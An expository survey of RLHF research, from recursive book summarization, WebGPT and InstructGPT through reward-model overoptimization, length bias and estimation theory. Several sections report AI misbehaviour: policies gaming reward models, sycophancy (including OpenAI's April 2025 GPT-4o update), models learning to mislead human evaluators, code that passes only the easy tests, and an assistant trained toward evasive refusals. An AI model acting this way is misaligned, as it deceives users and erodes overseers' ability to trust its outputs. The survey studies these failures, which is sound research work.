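Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post takes minutes, but a labeler has to read a whole novel before comparing two summaries of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that reading a book took over 12 hours on average and writing a summary took another hour. They got around this by dividing the task:

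1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 of them for an average book.
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of earlier passages, for context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The process repeats, usually for one or two more levels, until a single summary remains.

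The same model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, wrote the summaries at every level. It was trained first to imitate labelers' summaries, then on their comparisons of summaries. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they did not need to know the book. The project collected on the order of 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. Labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the same time.

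Wu and colleagues also ran something close to the test missing in 2020, comparing imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning on opening passages, using the 6-billion-parameter model. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a policy trained on 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison took 1.8 minutes and a demonstration 6.5, so the better policy also required about a third less of the labelers' time (roughly 1,400 hours against 2,200). Comparisons seem to become useful once a model can already write a decent summary and further demonstrations teach it little. This is better evidence for the procedure than the 2020 win rates, though it covers one task and one model size.

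To test summaries of whole books, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all of which were published too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but its average score was far below that of the human summaries. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at 175 billion parameters, and the gap was smaller at 6 billion.

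These judges also came from the project's own pool of labelers, but they had read the books, so they could catch failures that no comparison during training would have penalized. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Many summaries read like lists of events. Errors could add up even when each step looked fine against its own input, and scores for whole books were well below those for any single step.

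Training on the upper levels did not bring the expected improvement. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, plus one step of combining summaries, did about as well as models trained at every level, and the last of those models was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues never found out why. They suggest, among other explanations, that the labels got worse, because labelers agreed less often when the summaries they had to work from were confusing.

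Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning also had a drawback. At one point the model very often began its summaries by saying that some character "reflects". From then on, the team started each round from the latest supervised model instead of the latest trained policy.

### Answers with sources

Later in 2021, *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, addressed a different obstacle to good labels. A labeler may not know whether a paragraph about how vaccines work is true, so the model had to show its sources.

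WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that uses a text-only web browser. It reads the question and part of a page, then issues a command such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The program saves the quotes, and when browsing ends the model writes an answer from them. GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so the team first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. Labelers compared two answers to the same question, each with its quotes, and could declare a tie, which the reward model treated as a 50% chance of either answer winning. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained its final reward models on 16,000 of them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

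In the best system, the 175-billion-parameter model, trained only to imitate the demonstrations, answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked one answer. Labelers preferred this answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning, using PPO against the same reward model, labelers preferred its answers to the imitation-only model's just 58% of the time. Using both methods was hardly better than choosing the best of 64 alone.

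Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. With 64 attempts, the system can visit more websites and evaluate what it found with hindsight. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n sampling, so its scores may have been less reliable for a policy trained with PPO. Reinforcement learning still helped when there was too little computing time for repeated attempts.

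Its reward models improved more with additional data than with greater size. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4, though the trend for size was noisy. Stiennon's team had found larger gains from size, so there was no general rule about which to increase first.

The 175-billion-parameter system's answers beat those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally get a model past 50%, which suggests that the comparisons helped. Its answers also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the best earlier system.

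In the test that produced the 56% figure, labelers followed the same procedure and detailed criteria as in the training comparisons. For the 69% figure, the team hired new contractors, gave them only brief instructions, and removed the citations to hide which answer came from the model. These judges were independent, but they had no sources to check, and differences in style could still reveal the model's answer. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few careless replies. Nakano and colleagues consider the first test more meaningful, but the second is better evidence of whether people outside the project would like the answers.

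Neither shows that the answers were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. It scored higher than GPT-3 but not higher than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it warned about cuts instead of seven years' bad luck. But when asked about wishes made in dreams, it cited an unreliable source and wrote that thought alone can make a wish come true.

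The team also recognized that because its method rewarded answers whose quotes convinced labelers, a model could earn that reward by finding convincing quotes and ignoring opposing evidence. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions in a question.

In DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), a program made sure that each quote appeared word for word in its source, and people judged whether the quote supported the claim. The system could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. Raters found 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions good and well supported, and 90% when it skipped the third of questions with the lowest scores. But GopherCite sometimes gave false answers supported by accurate quotes from mistaken pages.

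### InstructGPT

Labelers sorted a sample of prompts from customers of OpenAI's GPT-3 service and found that only 4% asked for a summary. About 46% asked for some other piece of writing, and 11% asked for ideas. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on similar prompts, which people had typed into a test page for earlier versions of the model.

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors, choosing them with a test of how well they spotted harmful text and responded to sensitive topics. The contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and these demonstrations were of much higher quality than the Reddit summaries. The contractors also ranked model responses to 33,000 prompts, and the team then used PPO to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

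In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table shows how often labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to other models of the same size.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples of good responses in its prompt | 71% |
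| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The 73% is the most informative figure about the procedure, because the comparison is with the model from which reinforcement learning started. Much of the gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 comes from telling or showing the model what people want, but rankings and PPO still added a good deal. They also took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues put the total for training the largest model, including the training on demonstrations, at less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

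FLAN and T0 did badly because researchers built those collections from tasks a program can score, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for tasks like these.

The prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because people had written them for an earlier version of it. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed. The judges had also supplied the training labels, so the team tried a second group of labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the policy had learned more than the tastes of the original 40 labelers.

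But the second group came from the same labeling companies, and neither group consisted of the customers who wrote the prompts. A labeler had to guess what a stranger meant by a request and then judge how well the response met it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to the preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to human values more broadly.

Labelers also changed their criteria, from putting helpfulness to the user first during training, even when the request might be harmful, to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team says these last two were what it really cared about, but that training for them would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse.

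InstructGPT's results on other measures were more mixed than its win rates. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and often answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true.

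### Helpful and harmless at once

At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues (2021) approached the conflict between helping and refusing more directly. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula the InstructGPT team also adopted. Without yet using reinforcement learning, the Anthropic researchers compared ways for models of up to 52 billion parameters to learn from examples of good and bad responses. Models trained to rank responses did much better than models trained to imitate the good ones, and often gained more from added size. Training a reward model first on votes from public websites such as Stack Exchange could also give it a head start on learning from paid workers' labels. These tests measured how well a model could tell good responses from bad ones, which doesn't guarantee that a policy trained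 on its scores would write better ones.

The next year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained the policy in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and chose between them. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic largely let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas OpenAI wrote detailed instructions.

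The main change to the procedure was its schedule. About once a week, the team trained a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far, then gave the new policy to the crowdworkers. The data came in regular batches, without the half-hour deadlines of 2019.

Anthropic's trained models did better than the originals on almost all the standard language tests, whereas InstructGPT had needed an extra pretraining term to limit its declines. Scale partly explains the difference, since Anthropic's smallest models did get worse.

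Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) compares two versions of the assistant, one trained only on helpfulness data and the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Both followed instructions much better than the model they started from, and the one trained on both kinds of data was far more harmless. But that version also learned to be evasive, because "I can't help with that" is a very harmless response and crowdworkers had rewarded it in conversations where they were trying to cause trouble. A single harmlessness score couldn't distinguish politely explaining why the assistant wouldn't help from refusing to discuss the subject. Crowdworkers also ranked the finished models, so the ranking reflected whatever they had taken "harmless" to mean.

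In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind tried to make the labels more specific by writing a list of rules for its dialogue agent Sparrow, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human. Raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule and then said whether it had. Their labels showed which behavior had failed, which an overall preference does not. Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence, and raters thought the evidence supported its factual answers 78% of the time. When raters tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. That rate depends on how hard and how cleverly they tried, so it can't be read as a failure rate in ordinary use.

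### The procedure's place in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT's success made the procedure standard, and the datasets grew. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models lists more than 1.4 million comparisons, which its labelers supplied in weekly batches. The leading American companies publish much less about their newest models, so outsiders don't know how many human comparisons go into a current chatbot.

By then some comparisons no longer came from people. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept the human labels for helpfulness but had a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness, guided by a short list of written principles. This is much cheaper than paying people to read disturbing text, and anyone can read the principles. Human judgment about harmlessness now enters through a page of instructions instead of thousands of choices, and the results also depend on what the judging model has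 already learned about how to apply those instructions.

The larger change came from tasks where a program can check the result. According to *PaperGym* (2026), reinforcement learning with such checks has become the dominant way to train models to reason after pretraining. The reward for a mathematics problem can be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward for code can depend on passing a set of tests. These rewards require neither a fitted reward model nor human labelers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that learned preferences can score almost anything but need labels and are hard to inspect, while checked rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check.

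Many developers use both programs and learned reward models to score responses. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes a last stage of reinforcement learning in which programs scored mathematics and code, and learned reward models scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the version published in *Nature* that September, another DeepSeek language model, rather than people, made the comparisons for helpfulness. The team used the learned rewards only near the end of the stage because the policy began to exploit them in longer runs.

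A third kind of reward, based on a rubric, or list of criteria for a response, has become popular for open-ended requests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists this approach alongside human feedback and checked answers as one of the main forms of reinforcement learning for language models. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might require the answer to give the usual dose, mention the main interactions and say when to see a doctor. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that large developers combine rubrics, programs and language-model judges.

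Comparisons are still useful with rubrics, because someone has to judge whether a rubric is good. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for a prompt and a second uses it to choose between two responses. Both receive a reward when the choice matches the preference in the dataset. Stiennon's labelers produced the same kind of pairwise data, but here it trains models to state and apply criteria instead of to predict a single score.

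An earlier problem with judges has also recurred. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training on rubric scores. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges that did not use them preferred the original, even when a stronger model had done the scoring during training.

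## What happens when the reward model is optimized too far

Some of a reward model's scores will be wrong, and a policy trained to get high scores tends to produce responses whose scores are too high. Beyond some point, the responses get worse as their scores keep rising. This is called overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

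### How selection finds the errors

Suppose the true rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 0.5. If we draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, its score averages 2.16, but its true reward averages only 1.44. The other 0.72 is error, because a response that the reward model overrates is more likely to have the highest score.

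Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this situation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

In the example, the true reward is on average two thirds of the score, so it still rises whenever the score does. Random error of this kind can't explain why responses get worse.

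Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from the policy drifting toward responses unlike the judged ones, where patterns in the data no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the longest judged answer. The policy then produces longer answers, which takes it further from the data. The reward model's errors on these answers need not average zero, and there are no labels there to correct them.

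In one example, they drew many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from a language model. A small reward model picked the best answer, and a much larger reward model stood in for the true judge. With 10 answers to choose from, the small model picked a sponge. With 100, it picked a statement about tornadoes, which it scored higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but the larger model scored lower (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the larger model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A person would presumably prefer the sponge, so the larger model makes mistakes too.

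### The 2020 test with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against a reward model for Reddit summaries. They used PPO to train policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Policies that had moved slightly from the supervised model wrote better summaries. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model predicted more improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. One of these policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with targets of 6 to 10 nats in the 2019 style experiments.

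The team also used best-of-n sampling to select summaries by ROUGE. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a learned reward. So they could optimize the learned reward further than ROUGE before quality fell, but not indefinitely.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, or "gold" model. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's scores had a mean of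 0 and a variance of 1.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with a and b fitted separately for each method. Here a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly they are lost. The team found these formulas by trial and error, with no theory behind them, so it matters that the first one passed a real test. They chose it from data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

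For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a²/4b, where d = a/2b and the slope a − 2bd is zero. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the maximum.) The paper shows the fitted values only in graphs. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the score there is 1.25.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
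|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Going from 64 samples to 1,400 raises the score by only 0.10, and going on to 60,000 lowers it by about as much. With these values the score would return to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, but best-of-n could never get that far in practice because it would need around 200 billion samples. PPO can. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

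As in the 2020 summarization work, PPO needed more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. It also diverged further before over-optimization lowered the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, though PPO's gold score peaked slightly higher.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. For PPO, a stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew and b fell smoothly, so the early gains were similar but lasted longer. More data also helped, although the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, barely below the 0.693 of guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass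 over 8,000 gave 0.655.

Two other results were more surprising. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Also, at any given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without one, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty can still be useful, because someone without a gold model can't measure where the gold score peaks and needs some other way to stop before then.

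How far a given amount of data allows a team to go was still unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this for a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed divergence and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the starting policy is at most

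$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Two limits apply to the reward a policy can gain. First, a policy that stays within K nats of one that doesn't depend on the rewards can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels give no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of these relevant responses, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

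In practice, the divergence budget should grow with log(pM). If one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01), M = 300,000 comparisons support a budget of roughly 8 nats, and ten times as many would add only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. They reweighted or selected from existing responses instead of training a policy, and the labels did not come from people. The results are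 good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

One remedy is to fit several reward models to the same comparisons from different random starting points. They should agree on familiar responses and disagree on strange ones. If five models score a response 2.9, 3.1, 2.7, 3.0 and 0.4, the average is 2.42, but a cautious trainer can use the minimum, 0.4, and remove most of the incentive to write it. (Theorists justify similar caution with lower bounds on the reward.)

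In 2024 Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in a version of the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped. In best-of-n sampling, cautious scoring nearly eliminated overoptimization and improved the final result by up to 70%. With PPO, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. However, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models can make the same mistake. For example, if they have all learned that longer is better, they won't disagree about a long answer.

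Fresh labels address the shift directly, since people judge what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\log k$$

With b = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is 1.39. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, which can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Under them, fresh labels leave a unchanged, so they don't remove the ordinary random error in the first example. The 2019 comparison of online and offline labels is only weak evidence that fresh labels help when the judges are human.

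### Longer answers

In the gold-model experiments the labels are correct by definition, so every error comes from the reward model. With human labels, the reward model may fail to predict what labelers would choose, or the labelers may choose something other than what they would want if they had more time or knowledge. More labels of the same kind can fix the first problem, but they also train the reward model to reproduce the labelers' mistakes more accurately.

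The best-documented error of the reward model concerns length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT's human comparisons, Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and RLCD, a set of artificially generated dialogue preferences. To separate the effect of length from everything else, they grouped responses by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained policies on a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length.

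| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at similar length | Win rate over starting model, learned reward | Win rate over starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT's questions, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favor long answers. That bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those responses were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the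 policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

A longer answer can contain more of what a reader needs, so favoring length can be reasonable, but the 2020 reward model for summaries favored it more than the labelers did.

Attempts to correct for length had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 49% of the time. The same change on RLCD shortened answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and they won 41% of comparisons. A direct penalty on length made training fail on two of the three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the reward model's correlation with length, but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%. The model had apparently learned little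 from that dataset besides a preference for length. Augmenting the data worked better, reducing the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length changed the tradeoff between divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

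### When the labelers are wrong

Labelers themselves can reward the wrong thing, as they may have done with the copied summaries of 2019. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a likely example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of task (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). In existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimizing against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

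Comparisons probably aren't the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every model trained further. Those later stages include supervised fine-tuning, so the habit seems to start before models are trained on comparisons. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, also point out that researchers generally don't check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic, which leaves some doubt about what these studies measure.

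More worryingly, training may make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers before and after PPO. For questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but accuracy hardly improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering setup, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

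Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these figures and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, though they don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment is also limited because its reward didn't come from human comparisons. A program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, a rule designed to imitate how the students checked code. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that a policy can fool people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces one that does.

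### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

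The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". These were the company's own early assessments, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. The ratings also came from users judging single responses, not from paid labelers comparing them.

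The checks before release were similar to the ones researchers had relied on since 2019. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But if users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score better in a trial that measures approval. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively.

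Afterward, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat behavior problems in a model as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

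## How accurately comparisons reveal a reward

Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to more comparisons can withstand more optimization, but a team can't use their curves to work out how many comparisons it needs for a given accuracy. Theorists study that question by assuming that labelers choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model predicts. The fitted reward can then be wrong only because the data are limited, and theorists can prove how large the error can be.

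### The setting and its predecessors

Zhu and colleagues describe each prompt x and response y by a feature vector φ(x, y), a list of d numbers, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

In a language model, φ would be the input vector to the reward model's last layer, and θ would be that layer's weights. The theory assumes φ is known and fixed, so fitting the reward model only means finding θ. Each feature vector has length at most L and θ has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. The n comparisons are collected in advance. The estimate is the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which for pairs means minimizing the same logistic loss Stiennon and colleagues used.

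Much of this builds on older work on ranking. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied d items, such as chess players, each with an unknown score and no features. That approach can't work for language models, where almost every response is a new item and labelers never compare responses to different prompts. Shared features solve this because a choice between two summaries of one post provides information about θ, which also determines the rewards for every other post.

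A second line of work concerns dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries not to pick too many bad ones. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee extended this to comparisons of whole sequences of actions in *Dueling RL* (2021). Zhu and colleagues credit both lines of work for their first result and claim only a small improvement in the rate. Their own additions mostly concern rankings and the policy that results from the fitted reward.

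### A bound on the error

For comparison i, let z_i be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. The reward gap between the two responses is then θ · z_i. The theory measures the error of an estimate with

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((\hat\theta - \theta^\star)\cdot z_i\big)^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

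where θ\* is the truth. This is the typical error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that labelers compared. Suppose a reward depends on accuracy and length, and the estimated weights are off by 0.1 and 2. If 99 of 100 comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit in accuracy only, and one is between responses that differ by one unit in length only, the weighted error is 0.22. Without that last comparison it would be 0.1, and the large mistake about length would not count at all. (A policy that starts writing longer answers would still suffer from it.)

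Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

Here C is an unspecified constant, and γ depends on how large the reward gaps can be. The small number λ is needed when the comparisons leave some direction in feature space uncovered. All we know about θ in such a direction is that its length is at most B, which is where the term λB² comes from. If the comparisons cover every direction, λ can be zero.

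The error then shrinks like the square root of (d + log(1/δ))/n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Lowering the chance of failure, δ, from 5% to 0.05% only raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 7.6, which hardly matters when d is in the hundreds. The rate can't be improved much, since Shah and colleagues proved for their simpler problem that no method can bring the squared error below the order of d/n.

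For the GPT-2 model used in the 2019 experiments, d would be 1,280. With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.15 for 60,000 comparisons and 0.51 for 5,000, before multiplying by C and dividing by γ. The second value looks too large to be much use, but 5,000 choices were enough for the 2019 style tasks. One possible reason is that the responses differed noticeably in far fewer than 1,280 directions. In the proof, d is an upper limit on a sum over directions, and when λ is positive, directions in which the compared responses barely differ add almost nothing to that sum.

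### Why the bound holds

The proof compares two properties of the loss, and both are easier to see with λ = 0.

The first is its curvature. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, many values of θ explain the data almost equally well. Let p_i be the probability that the first response wins comparison i. If we move θ in some direction v, the second derivative of the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(v\cdot z_i)^2 \;\ge\; \gamma\,\|v\|_\Sigma^2$$

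where γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. The norm weighted by Σ was chosen because it matches this curvature.

The second is the slope of the loss at the true θ\*. With unlimited data it would be zero, but with n comparisons it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (o_i - p_i)\, z_i$$

where o_i is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each o_i − p_i averages zero, is never larger than 1 in size and is independent of the others, so the terms mostly cancel. A standard inequality for sums of this kind shows that the slope, measured in the norm that goes with Σ⁻¹, is at most about √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

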